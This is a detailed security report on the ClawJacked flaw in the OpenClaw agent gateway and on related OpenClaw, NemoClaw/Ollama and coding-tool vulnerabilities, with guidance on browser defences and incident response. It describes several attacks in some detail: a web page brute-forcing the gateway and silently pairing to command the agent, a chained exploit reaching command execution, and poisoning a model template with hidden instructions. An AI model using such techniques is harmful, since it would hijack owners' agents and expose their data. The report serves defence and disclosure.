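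The chat channels are their clearest example. OpenClaw lets an owner list the people who may give the agent orders. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, every user has a permanent ID and a display name they can change. OpenClaw accepted a match between the list and either one. If an owner had listed "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The developers made the same mistake with other services, including Telegram, Discord and Google Chat, and 13 advisories share this cause. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for checking identity would have prevented all 13.

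The developers had written a test to confirm that the agent accepted Telegram users by username. When they fixed the flaw, they kept the test and reversed its expected result. buerbaumer and Steinberger had also tested that the localhost exemption behind ClawJacked worked. In both cases, the developers intended the behavior that turned out to be the flaw, and their tests confirmed it.

The study also includes ten advisories about webhooks, where OpenClaw accepted messages without properly checking who had sent them, often because of a deliberate exception for localhost or a proxy. The same two kinds of exception contributed to ClawJacked and CVE-2026-32302, but in a different part of the program.

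Suwansathit and colleagues describe how three weaknesses involving the gateway could combine to let a request by the language model lead to commands running on the owner's computer. The agent's tools could connect to a gateway address an attacker had chosen, this could reveal the login token, and someone with the token could then change the rules for approving commands. The researchers worked this out from the advisories and the code changes that fixed the weaknesses, and they do not report trying the whole attack.

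The researchers count 121 gateway advisories in one place and 40 in another, because their detailed sections rely partly on an earlier set of 190 advisories. They also list one gateway code change under a different advisory from the one in GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026). An advisory is also not always a separate flaw. GitLab's *GHSA-x49q-fhhm-r9jf* is a withdrawn duplicate of another notice, about a flaw that let a logged-in connection claim administrator rights it should not have had. These problems affect the exact counts more than the argument, which rests on the researchers' reading of particular repairs.

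Their scheme also fits ClawJacked poorly. They divide an attack into six stages, starting with the attacker's way in, and mark which parts of OpenClaw matter at each stage. For the way in, they mark chat channels, add-ons and communication between agents, but not the gateway's WebSocket connections, which were the way in for ClawJacked. Oasis's attack also skipped their second stage, manipulating what the language model believes, which is supposed to be the distinctive feature of attacks on agents.

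### What the maintainers count as a flaw

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets out a much simpler view of trust. Each gateway is for one owner or for a team whose members trust one another. Anyone logged in as an operator is trusted throughout the gateway, and once a phone or computer is paired, commands sent to it count as the owner's. People who don't trust each other should run separate gateways, ideally on separate computers.

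It follows that the maintainers reject many reports that a researcher might consider flaws. Among other things, they normally take no action on reports that

- trick the language model with hidden instructions but don't get past a login, a policy or a sandbox
- assume that people sharing a gateway are trying to attack each other
- object that a logged-in operator can read stored conversations
- concern only a gateway on localhost, such as one that doesn't tell browsers to insist on encryption.

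The project's security policy, as copied in Docs.rs' *moe-reference 1.3.5*, also requires a reporter to show an effect on one of OpenClaw's documented trust boundaries. If the only finding is that OpenClaw treats two similar commands differently, the maintainers class it as hardening, not a vulnerability.

ClawJacked clearly qualifies as a flaw under these rules. Oasis got past both the gateway's login and pairing, and the login is the first boundary in the maintainers' list, so their phrase "hardening gap" looks even less suitable. The last item in the list above is also badly worded. Its encryption example is harmless enough, but ClawJacked showed that a gateway that listens only on localhost can still have a serious flaw that a website can use.

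The trust model makes sense for a personal assistant. An owner should be able to have the agent delete a file, so a researcher who reports that a logged-in owner can do this has not found a vulnerability. A clear rule also saves the maintainers from spending time on hundreds of such reports.

The drawback is that nearly everything depends on the login. depthfirst's researcher pointed out that someone with a stolen token could turn off both the confirmation prompts and the sandbox, because owners manage those protections through the gateway too. With the current default settings, there may be no prompts to turn off. depthfirst wrote in February that OpenClaw by default asked before running dangerous commands, but the maintainers now describe running commands without asking as the intended default for a single trusted owner.

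Suwansathit and colleagues want the gateway to check who started each command (the owner, the agent or another session) as well as whether the connection had logged in. The maintainers, by contrast, treat a successful login as sufficient evidence that the owner is in charge, although in ClawJacked it showed only that someone had guessed the password. But checking who started a command would have helped only if the gateway could distinguish the intruder from the owner, and after the silent pairing Oasis's code looked like one of the owner's own devices. Better checks inside the gateway would therefore protect more against a manipulated agent than against an intruder who logs in as the owner.

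The maintainers have partly adopted the researchers' view of the agent. In April they fixed a flaw that let the agent change gateway settings it should not have controlled. They explained that the model "is not a trusted principal", according to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*. Since version 2026.4.23, the gateway has let the agent change only a short list of settings. Before that, the developers had listed the forbidden settings, so the agent could change any they forgot to include.

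### Weak design or heavy scrutiny

The count of 470 advisories in eleven weeks depends as much on how hard people look for flaws as on how many exist. If two programs each contain 1,000 flaws and researchers find 470 in one and 20 in the other, the first will look more than 20 times worse, even though both are equally flawed.

From 31 January to 16 February, advisories for OpenClaw appeared at a little over four a day, mostly from one coordinated audit. In the last 12 days of February the rate rose to more than 12 a day, and then it fell to about five. The increase probably came from more researchers arriving, often with automated tools such as depthfirst's, rather than from the software briefly getting worse. Two people independently reported the January flaw, which also suggests that many people were looking for flaws.

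Open reporting also raises the count. The maintainers published an advisory for CVE-2026-41333 even though they considered it narrow and of low severity. A company that fixed such flaws quietly would have a shorter record and a better reputation, but its software would be no safer. The maintainers' rules lower the count for some types of flaw. They usually close reports of attacks that only trick the model, so the 11 advisories about text reaching the model are very weak evidence of how easy it is to trick.

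But heavy scrutiny doesn't explain why so many of the flaws are alike. Researchers repeatedly found an exception for localhost or a proxy, or a check that one route had and another lacked. If the design were sound and the developers had merely been unlucky with details, researchers should have found a mixture of unrelated errors.

The central mistake of ClawJacked was to treat a browser on the owner's computer as if it were the owner. OpenClaw's developers made the same mistake outside the gateway, in the Browser Relay, a separate local program that lets the agent work with tabs in the owner's browser. Affected versions checked that a connection came from the same computer but did not require a secret or block other websites, according to Miggo's *GHSA-mr32-vwc2-5j6h*. If the relay's extension was active, a malicious site could potentially read information from the owner's other tabs.

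Flaws repaired after the Texas A&M study ended also fit its conclusion. Until version 2026.4.22, anyone who could reach the gateway could read some of the control page's settings without a token, although similar requests required one. The maintainers fixed this by sending the request for those settings through the same login check as the others, according to OSV's *GHSA-93rg-2xm5-2p9v*.

CVE-2026-43585 is more serious. In some set-ups the gateway read its secret only when it started, so a token that the owner had replaced could keep working. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) rates the flaw 9.2, which is critical. That seems high for a flaw that requires the attacker to already have an old token. But depthfirst had told owners in February to replace any token that might have leaked, and an owner with one of these set-ups could have done so without locking the thief out.

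So the number of reported flaws is probably due mostly to the scrutiny, but their pattern comes from the design. SecurityWeek credits OpenClaw for its recent security work but calls security failings the most consistent news about the project. Reports should decline as researchers run out of easy finds or lose interest, but the pattern will change only if the developers replace scattered checks with shared ones, as they did in March when they made the origin check apply to every browser connection.

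## Similar flaws in other local AI programs, and what browsers now block

Six months after ClawJacked, Oasis reported that a web page could also take control of a model server set up by NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for running OpenClaw more safely. Other researchers had found similar flaws in AI coding tools in 2025 and January 2026. Most of these programs had no login at all, so an attacker didn't need to guess a password. Browser makers have since begun to require the user's permission before a public website can connect to a program on their computer.

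### NVIDIA NemoClaw

NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). It runs the agent in a sandbox that limits which files, network addresses and programs the agent can reach. Owners can use a model on a company's servers or run one on their own hardware with Ollama, an open-source program. The flaw affected owners who chose Ollama.

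Ollama normally listens only on localhost. The agent inside NemoClaw's sandbox could not reach it because the sandbox has its own separate network, so NemoClaw made Ollama accept connections on all of the computer's network addresses. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) reports that any device on the same Wi-Fi network could then use Ollama directly, because Ollama has no login. The researchers also found that the setting turned off one of Ollama's two checks against web pages, and that a malicious page could get past the other.

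Ollama's developers had added the missing check after the security company NCC Group reported in 2024 that websites could reach Ollama, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026). NVIDIA's developers had therefore switched off a protection against this kind of attack, probably without realising it. Owners were also unlikely to notice, because the installer displayed "Using Ollama on localhost:11434".

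A web page that reached Ollama could run prompts on the owner's hardware, read the computer's name, delete models or fill the disk with new ones. Itach and Luz were most worried that a page could change the template that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker could then add hidden instructions to every later conversation, and starting a new chat would not remove them.

In their demonstration, Itach and Luz asked the agent a simple question, opened the malicious page, and asked the same question again. The second answer included a marker that their hidden instruction had told the model to add, which is good evidence that a web page could change the agent's behavior. They also warn that an attacker could make the agent write insecure code or send files elsewhere, but they do not report testing whether the model would obey such instructions.

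They describe the change as invisible to the user because the model's name and size stay the same. That is true in ordinary use, but Ollama shows the template on request, so an owner could find the added text by comparing it with the original.

An owner who had installed the ClawJacked fix and used a strong token could still have been vulnerable, because the attacker never had to log in to OpenClaw's gateway. The sandbox would still have protected many of the owner's files, but it would have done much less to protect any email or code repositories the owner had let the agent use.

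The Hacker News reported no known attacks as of 25 August, the day Oasis published. There is no public count of people who ran NemoClaw with Ollama.

### How NVIDIA responded

NVIDIA published a security bulletin and a CVE number, CVE-2026-65105, on the same day. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) repeated the warning a day later.

NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* describes the fix for Mac and Linux, which puts Ollama back on localhost behind a proxy. The agent's requests now go through the proxy, which requires a random 24-byte token. This token is as hard to guess as Ben's 48-character hexadecimal token in the earlier example.

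The published accounts disagree about which version contains the fix. Luz told The Hacker News that it was 0.0.35. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) found that NVIDIA's bulletin listed 0.0.25 as both affected and fixed. Versions 0.0.35 and later have the fix by either account, but users of 0.0.25 cannot tell from the version number whether they have it.

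The fix for Windows came later. Luz said that NVIDIA had added only a warning on Windows, and NVIDIA's guide for version 0.0.35 still describes a Windows set-up in which Ollama accepts connections from other computers. *Set Up Ollama*, a later NVIDIA guide, says that NemoClaw keeps Ollama on localhost on Windows too, and will not use a copy of Ollama whose check is switched off. This guide is undated, but The Hacker News found the old set-up in NVIDIA's code on 25 August, so the change probably came after that.

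A Windows user could easily have missed this, because the CVE entry mentions only Linux. The severity score is also questionable. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65105* (2026) gives NVIDIA's score as 8.1 under CVSS version 3.1, with no loss of integrity, although Itach and Luz had altered the model. Counting a high loss of integrity would raise the score to 8.8. NVIDIA's analysts also assumed an attacker on the same local network and no action by the user, which suggests they were scoring direct access from another device rather than the attack through a web page.

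Oasis again had a commercial reason to stress the danger. SiliconANGLE reports that the security company Cyera had agreed in July to buy Oasis for about $1 billion. Luz argues that a sandbox does little to restrict actions an agent is authorised to take. That argument helps sell Oasis's product, but it is sound here because the attacker altered a model server outside the sandbox.

### Coding tools without a login

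Three other cases involve tools for programmers.

The extensions that connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to code editors ran a local WebSocket server that did not require a login. According to the CVE record, CVE-2025-52882, a malicious web page could connect to the VS Code extension and read files on the computer. It could also run code in limited situations, if the user accepted a malicious prompt. Anthropic released a fix in June 2025.

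The same month, the maintainers of MCP Inspector fixed a more dangerous flaw, CVE-2025-49596. Developers use this program to test connections between language models and outside tools. Part of it could start other programs on the developer's computer and accepted requests without a login. Oligo Security showed that a website could use this part to run commands there. The maintainers added a token and an origin check.

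OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had a similar flaw until version 1.0.216, which came out before ClawJacked became public. It automatically started a local server that required no login. The server also let any website read its replies, which the same-origin policy normally prevents. According to the record for CVE-2026-22812, a website could use the server to run any command with the user's privileges.

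| Program | Safeguards missing | What a malicious page could do | Type of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (ClawJacked) | Origin check for some clients, rate limit, user approval | Guess a password, then command the agent | WebSocket |
| Claude Code extensions | Login, origin check | Read files through VS Code | WebSocket |
| MCP Inspector | Login, origin check | Run commands | Ordinary web request |
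| OpenCode | Login, origin check | Run commands | Ordinary web request |
| NemoClaw with Ollama | Login, one of two checks against web pages | Add hidden instructions to the model | Ordinary web request |

OpenClaw was the only one of the five with a login. The other four had no password for an attacker to guess, so a rate limit would not have helped.

An effective origin check would have helped in all five cases, but the NemoClaw case shows that comparing origins is not always enough. The Hacker News describes the standard remedy as checking both a request's origin and the host name it was addressed to. Ollama did both until NemoClaw's set-up disabled the host name check.

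In these cases, several teams, including some at large companies, made the same mistake as OpenClaw's developers by trusting connections from the user's own computer. The cases don't show how common such flaws are, because researchers generally publish only when they find one.

### Chrome's permission prompt

Browser makers can protect people from many of these flaws at once, including ones nobody has found yet. Google Chrome has a feature called Local Network Access, which requires a public website to get the user's permission before contacting a program on their computer or a device on their home network.

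Google (2025) announced the feature in June 2025. Its main aim was to stop websites from attacking routers and other home devices, or from using them to identify a visitor's network. At first, users had to turn it on. Chrome 142 turned it on by default in October 2025, but Winaero's *Google releases Chrome 142 with enhanced security* notes that the prompt did not yet apply to WebSockets.

On 19 February 2026, a week before Luz published ClawJacked, Chrome's developers announced plans to close this gap in version 147. In the discussion under Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), one of them, Hubert Chao, wrote that they had already delayed the change several times after talking to people who used local WebSockets. (Chromium is the open-source project on which Chrome is based.) Some websites legitimately need these connections. For example, QZ makes a program that lets web pages send documents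 to a printer, and it warned customers that the new prompt would interrupt the program's connection.

Chao put the use of local WebSocket connections at roughly 0.1%, based on Chrome's statistics. He thought the true need was probably lower, because some sites open these connections only to detect fraud.

The change reached ordinary users on 7 April 2026, according to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026). This was 40 days after Luz's post. The site's request now appears in the prompt as "Access other apps and services on this device".

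A few details make the protection stronger than a simple pop-up:

- A page must use https to ask for permission. From an unencrypted page, the connection simply fails, according to MDN's *Local network access*, a reference guide for web developers.
- Permission to contact programs on the same computer is separate from permission to contact other devices on the network.
- By default, an advert or other content from a different site that is embedded in a page cannot make these connections, unless the main page passes on its permission.
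- Chrome looks at the address that a connection actually reaches. Visualware, which makes network-testing software, warns its customers that giving a local program a public-looking name does not avoid the prompt.

Chrome's restriction had covered ordinary web requests since October 2025, before NemoClaw existed, so an up-to-date copy should have blocked the NemoClaw attack or at least asked the user for permission. Luz told The Hacker News that Oasis tested the full attack in Firefox on a Mac. Itach and Luz don't discuss Chrome's restriction in their report, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the attack worked equally well in every browser.

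### Firefox and Safari

Mozilla has built the same kind of protection into Firefox. Its developers extended the prompt to WebSockets in Firefox 154, according to Mozilla's *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*. They had considered version 153 but wanted to test the change for a full development cycle first. On Mozilla's usual release schedule, version 154 would have reached users in late summer 2026, several months after Chrome made the same change.

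Safari's position is less clear. Chromium's notice of February 2026 lists "No signal" for WebKit, the project behind Safari, meaning only that WebKit's developers had not given a public view. The notice has the same entry for Firefox, whose developers later made the change, so the entry is weak evidence of Apple's plans. The block that Luz saw in Safari on https pages apparently comes from an older rule against mixing encrypted and unencrypted connections, which would not apply to an unencrypted page.

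### Whether the prompt would have stopped ClawJacked

In February 2026, the prompt would not have stopped the attack in an ordinary copy of Chrome because it did not yet cover WebSockets. By 11 March, the developers were testing the wider restriction on half of Chrome beta installations, so a few people may have had some protection early.

Today Chrome would ask the user before the page first connected to the gateway, which would probably stop most attempts, even against someone who never updated OpenClaw. If the user clicked "Block" or ignored the prompt, the page could not guess any passwords. Firefox 154 should have the same effect.

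If the user clicked "Allow", an old version of OpenClaw would be as vulnerable as before. The permission applies to the website, not to each connection, so one click would be enough for 100,000 guesses. Companies such as QZ have to teach their customers to click "Allow", so an attacker could make the request seem plausible with a fake printing or video-call page.

The prompt could still greatly reduce the number of agents an attacker takes over. In the earlier illustration, 10,000 owners visited a malicious page and the attacker took over 200 agents. If only one visitor in 20 clicked "Allow", that number would fall to about ten. The one in 20 is a guess, and a convincing page might persuade more visitors to click.

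A hacked website is harder for browsers to block. Suppose an owner has allowed their company's printing page to contact local programs, and an attacker later adds code to that page. The browser would still treat it as the same website and might not ask for permission again.

Some people also don't get a prompt. Chromium's developers left WebView, the component that many Android apps use to display web pages, out of the restrictions. Companies can approve particular sites in advance for all their employees, or temporarily opt out. Someone using old versions of both their browser and OpenClaw would be no safer than in February.

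OpenClaw's fix is more reliable than the browser's prompt against the attack that Oasis demonstrated, because the gateway rejects connections from unknown websites without asking the owner. The prompt is more useful for programs whose developers have not yet noticed that they need such a check.

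## What users and organisations were told to do

OpenClaw's update protected owners who installed it from new ClawJacked attacks, but it did not remove an attacker who had already got in. The advice therefore also covers the login, the settings and the list of paired devices. It includes the passwords and keys for every connected account if someone may have broken in.

### Four steps for an owner

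In February, Luz told owners to install version 2026.2.25 or later with "the same urgency as any critical security patch". Version 2026.2.25 is now far too old because it lacks later fixes for gateways behind a trusted proxy, weak limits on password guessing, and tokens that kept working after being replaced. Owners should therefore install the latest stable release. Since September, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, the report on an update is kept if the connection drops, which should make it easier to check that the update finished.

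Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, explains that upgrading from an older release to version 2.0 moves conversations into a database. Anyone who wants to go back has to restore the old files first, and conversations started after the upgrade will not appear in the older version. Pogorelec recommends making a backup and checking that it works. Owners who suspect a past takeover have another reason to keep a backup, because the old transcripts are evidence.

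Next, an owner with a password should replace it with a long random token, which would have made guessing hopeless even on a vulnerable version. OpenClaw has a command that generates one. According to OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, a new secret takes effect without a restart only if the type of login stays the same, so an owner who switches from a password to a token has to restart the gateway. The last step in the developers' checklist is to confirm that the old secret no longer works.

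The third step is the security audit, a command that looks for risky settings. It checks who can message the agent, what the agent's tools can do, whether other computers can reach the gateway and who can read OpenClaw's files. It can also repair a few problems, for example by closing group chats open to anyone or tightening file permissions. OpenClaw's list of repairs does not include replacing a weak password.

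The audit was never a good test for ClawJacked. The developers tell owners to deal first with chats that let strangers use the agent's tools, and then with gateways open to the network. Those priorities are sensible, but an owner with neither problem could still have been vulnerable through a browser. The audit is more useful for limiting the damage, because it warns about settings such as letting the agent run any command without asking.

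Finally, the owner should review the paired devices. OpenClaw's command-line reference describes commands that list them and replace or cancel a device's token. Luz does not say what an attacker's device would look like in this list. If any entry is doubtful, it is safest to remove every device and pair the familiar ones again, which should take only a few minutes for someone with a phone and a laptop.

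It is better to update before removing devices. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the security notes for version 2.0, removing a device now also ends its old connection and the access of any worker programs tied to it. The notes list several related fixes, which suggests that removal did not always do this in earlier versions.

### Why an update may not end a takeover

The three repairs in version 2026.2.25 apply to new connections and new pairings. They do not remove devices that the gateway has already accepted, including any that a malicious page added before the update.

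The old device's own token might let the attacker back in even if Anna had changed the gateway's password. The attacker would first need a way to reach the gateway, which listens only on localhost. The new origin check should reject another web page, but an attacker with administrator rights could have changed the settings so that the gateway also accepted connections from the network. They could also get a program onto Anna's laptop later by some other route.

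If the agent had found a Slack key in Anna's files and sent it to the attacker, the attacker could keep using the key without OpenClaw until someone revoked it.

The table lists what an attack like this could leave behind. The items follow from the administrator rights that Luz described, and he does not report leaving any of them in his test.

| What the attacker may still have | What removes it | Included in OpenClaw's incident instructions? |
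|---|---|---|
| The gateway's password | Replacing it with a new random token | Yes |
| Keys for chat services and model providers | Replacing them at each service | Yes |
| Changed gateway settings | Reviewing the settings and correcting them | Yes |
| A paired device | Removing it from the device list | No |
| A scheduled task | Deleting it | No |
| Instructions added to the agent's saved memory | Restoring a clean copy or reinstalling | No |

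The missing steps matter especially for ClawJacked because the attack involved registering a device. An owner could follow the project's instructions exactly and never look at the device list.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) fills some of these gaps. It tells owners to check the agent's saved instructions for rules they did not write, and notes that an attacker can keep control through scheduled tasks, for example. It also advises reinstalling OpenClaw regularly, and immediately if it behaves strangely. Reinstalling is more reliable than looking for each change separately, but only if the owner restores a backup from before the takeover, since a later one could bring the attacker's changes back.

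Backups are also sensitive. According to Microsoft, a copy of the whole OpenClaw folder includes the credentials, but a copy of just the agent's workspace folder does not.

### The project's incident instructions

OpenClaw's developers divide the response to a suspected break-in into four stages:

1. Contain the problem. Stop the gateway, make it listen only on localhost, and restrict who can message the agent.
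2. Rotate, meaning replace, the credentials. Start with the gateway's token or password, then change the copies on other machines and the credentials for chat services and model providers.
3. Audit what happened. Read the logs and transcripts, look for recent changes to settings and plug-ins, and run the security audit again.
4. Collect evidence for a report, including the time, the OpenClaw version, what the attacker sent and what the agent did.

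These instructions suit a gateway that was open to the internet better than one taken over by ClawJacked. Stopping the gateway would have interrupted the attack, but making it listen only on localhost would not have helped, since Luz's team attacked a gateway already set up that way. The instructions also don't include installing an update. An owner who restarted a vulnerable gateway with another weak password could have lost control of it again the next time they opened a malicious page.

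The second stage is also too narrow for some victims, because the developers list only the credentials that OpenClaw itself uses. Luz warned that an attacker could have the agent search the owner's Slack history for keys, and those could belong to services that OpenClaw had never connected to. A developer whose agent could read a folder of company code would also need to replace any keys in that code.

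The owner should collect some evidence first, although the list puts this step last. The owner needs to write down the version number before updating, because it shows whether the flaw was present. It is also sensible to copy the transcripts before moving to version 2.0. Pogorelec notes that conversations in version 2.0's incognito mode disappear when the gateway restarts, so stopping the gateway erases that evidence.

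The developers ask whether the gateway was reachable from beyond localhost. For a typical ClawJacked victim it would not have been, and that answer could wrongly reassure whoever read the report. It would be more useful to ask whether the owner had used a browser on the same computer and which pages were open at the time, which the browser's history might still show.

### What the logs could show

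Before the repair, the two most distinctive parts of the attack, the password guessing and the silent pairing, gave the owner no warning.

Some of what the attacker did afterwards could have left a record. According to OpenClaw, the gateway's logs may include errors, web addresses and summaries of what the agent's tools did, while the transcripts can include file contents and command output. If an attacker told the agent to search Slack, the request and the results would probably have been in the transcript. But an attacker could also read the gateway's settings or list the connected devices without talking to the agent, and the transcripts would probably not have included those actions.

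By default, OpenClaw keeps its daily logs in the computer's temporary folder, which many systems empty when they restart, so someone who heard about ClawJacked in April might have had no logs left from February. The transcripts are in a permanent folder and should have lasted longer, unless the owner or an intruder deleted them.

A clean log from before version 2026.2.25 is therefore almost worthless as evidence that nothing happened.

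In repaired versions, the log now shows signs of password guessing. The gateway also counts failed logins separately for each website that connects from a browser on the same computer, so a malicious page that uses up its guesses should not lock the owner out of the control page. In version 2.0, the developers added a message history that records when messages were sent and handled but not their contents, and began recording decisions about the agent's actions. This should make a future break-in easier to reconstruct.

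The incident instructions still direct owners to the old transcript files, although version 2.0 moves conversations into a database. An owner who has upgraded and checks only those files could miss every conversation since then.

### Oasis's advice and Microsoft's

Luz ended his February post with four recommendations for organisations. They should find out which AI tools their developers run, update OpenClaw, review what each agent can access, and set up rules for agents as they do for employees' accounts. Only the update repairs the flaw, though a company has to find its copies of OpenClaw before it can update them. The access review limits what an attacker could reach. The rules for agents would also help with that, and they are the recommendation that leads to Oasis's own product.

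Microsoft's researchers were much stricter. They described OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and said it should not run on an ordinary personal or company computer. They advised organisations that wanted to try it to use a separate machine or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files and programs). They also said the agent should have its own accounts with few rights and no sensitive data, and that staff should watch it continuously and be ready to rebuild it.

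Microsoft published this advice on 19 February, a week before Luz's post, so it was not a response to ClawJacked. Its researchers were mainly worried about malicious skills and hidden instructions in text the agent reads. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* gives similar advice, describing OpenClaw as a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox.

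Even so, Microsoft's advice would have protected people from ClawJacked better than most of Luz's. A developer who followed it on 19 February and put OpenClaw on a spare computer that nobody used for browsing would have been safe from the attack before anyone announced or fixed the flaw, whereas an update can protect people only after someone has found it. An attacker who did break in would have found a few test accounts instead of the developer's email.

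An owner can isolate OpenClaw in a container, a lighter form of separation that keeps a program's files apart from the rest of the computer. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway that detects it is in a container listens on more than localhost by default. If the container runs on the developer's everyday laptop and the laptop forwards connections to it, a web page can still reach the gateway. The container would limit the files an attacker could read, but not prevent the password guessing. An encrypted tunnel from the laptop to a separate machine would have the same weakness while open.

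Microsoft also suggests searches that companies can run to find OpenClaw on their computers. One checks 30 days of records for programs named openclaw, moltbot or clawdbot. It would miss copies from when the project was called Warelay, though probably few of those remain. A bigger gap is that it covers only computers that report to Microsoft's security software, so it would probably miss an employee's own laptop. Another search looks for agents that open a command line or download files. This could reveal an intruder's orders, but agents also do these things for their owners, so staff would have to tell the two apart.

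Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it matches most of its recommendations to its own security products. Its most important advice, to use a separate machine and separate accounts, doesn't require any of those products.

OpenClaw's developers partly agree with Microsoft. For an agent that a company team shares, they recommend a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own accounts and browser profile. They differ from Microsoft on personal agents, which they are happy for people to run on their own computers.

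### What isolation costs

The obvious objection to Microsoft's advice is that it makes the agent much less useful. An agent on a separate computer with a new, empty email account would be unable to find the iPad receipt in the developers' example for version 2.0. Shea-Blymyer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), called this the "fundamental tension" in such systems, because more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

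Some tasks need less access than people give them. OpenClaw's developers also describe an agent that watches the owner's inbox for emails from their children's school and sends a Telegram message about anything important. The owner could automatically forward the school's emails to a separate account and give the agent access only to that account. An attacker who took over the agent could then read the school's emails but not others, such as bank statements. This doesn't work for the receipt, because the owner can't predict which email the agent will need.

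Microsoft has since announced ways to make isolation easier. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents*, published in June 2026, describes lightweight barriers inside Windows that would limit which files and networks an agent's code can reach. These barriers, which were in early preview, could reduce the harm from a hijacked agent, but they would not by themselves stop a web page from guessing the gateway's password.

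A strict rule may also do little if employees ignore it. Seri, of Zafran Security, admitted to Fortune that there is little chance of suppressing people's curiosity about something like OpenClaw. A developer who knows the company has banned OpenClaw may install it without asking, and then nobody can remind them to update it. Luz concludes that organisations should concentrate on governing agents, and that the question is no longer whether to adopt them. Microsoft's researchers think the right decision for most organisations may be not to use OpenClaw at all.

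Microsoft's position seems right for computers that hold company code or customer data. The gateway had many more flaws after ClawJacked, and a company can't rely on every employee to update promptly. But a ban works better with an approved alternative, such as a virtual machine that the IT department sets up and updates. Someone experimenting at home with a single chat account has much less to lose and could reasonably settle for a random token and regular updates.

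### Government responses

China restricted the use of OpenClaw in March 2026, within weeks of Luz's post. OpenClaw's general risks are a more likely reason than ClawJacked, although the timing makes a connection possible. The maintainers had already fixed ClawJacked, so a government worried only about that flaw could have told people to update. By then, OpenClaw also had malicious skills and tens of thousands of gateways open to the internet, many of them on Chinese cloud servers.

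Australia's cyber agency led a group of countries in publishing guidance on AI agents in general, rather than on OpenClaw or this flaw in particular.

### Safer defaults in version 2.0

OpenClaw's developers say they began work on version 2.0 to simplify installation and improve the browser app. During that work, they also made many security changes, some directly relevant to ClawJacked.

Pogorelec reports that the set-up program now stops an installation that would open OpenClaw to the network without a login. That prevents a serious mistake, but it would not have protected ClawJacked's typical target, a gateway on localhost with a weak password. The change to device removal is more relevant. OpenClaw's developers also list new controls for pairing on the same computer and for failed logins from localhost, two areas where the old gateway's checks had been too lax.

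Pairing is also easier now because the gateway can automatically approve some machines on a private network after confirming their identity through SSH, a standard system for logging in to other computers. This is on by default, so owners who want to approve every device themselves have to turn it off. It is safer than the old rule because the gateway checks more than an address, but it still lets some devices in without asking the owner.

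The new version also lets owners limit a conversation to reading, or let the agent change files only in its workspace. Approval for a command now applies only to that exact command. Existing conversations keep their old settings, so owners who upgrade do not get all of this protection automatically.

OpenClaw's most important default is still to run the agent's commands directly on the owner's computer unless the owner sets up a sandbox. The developers also warn that OpenClaw's new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk, and that the controls for sharing an agent with other people are not a security boundary.

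In a later security guide, OpenClaw's developers describe the defaults as "conservative" and tell owners who keep them that they are "in good shape". This is mostly fair for network access, since the gateway normally listens only on localhost and strangers need approval before they can message the agent. It is less convincing for what the agent can do. According to the same guide, an agent with messaging tools can by default send messages across different conversations and chat services. An intruder who got past the login of a default installation could therefore do a great deal of harm unless the owner had already changed the settings.
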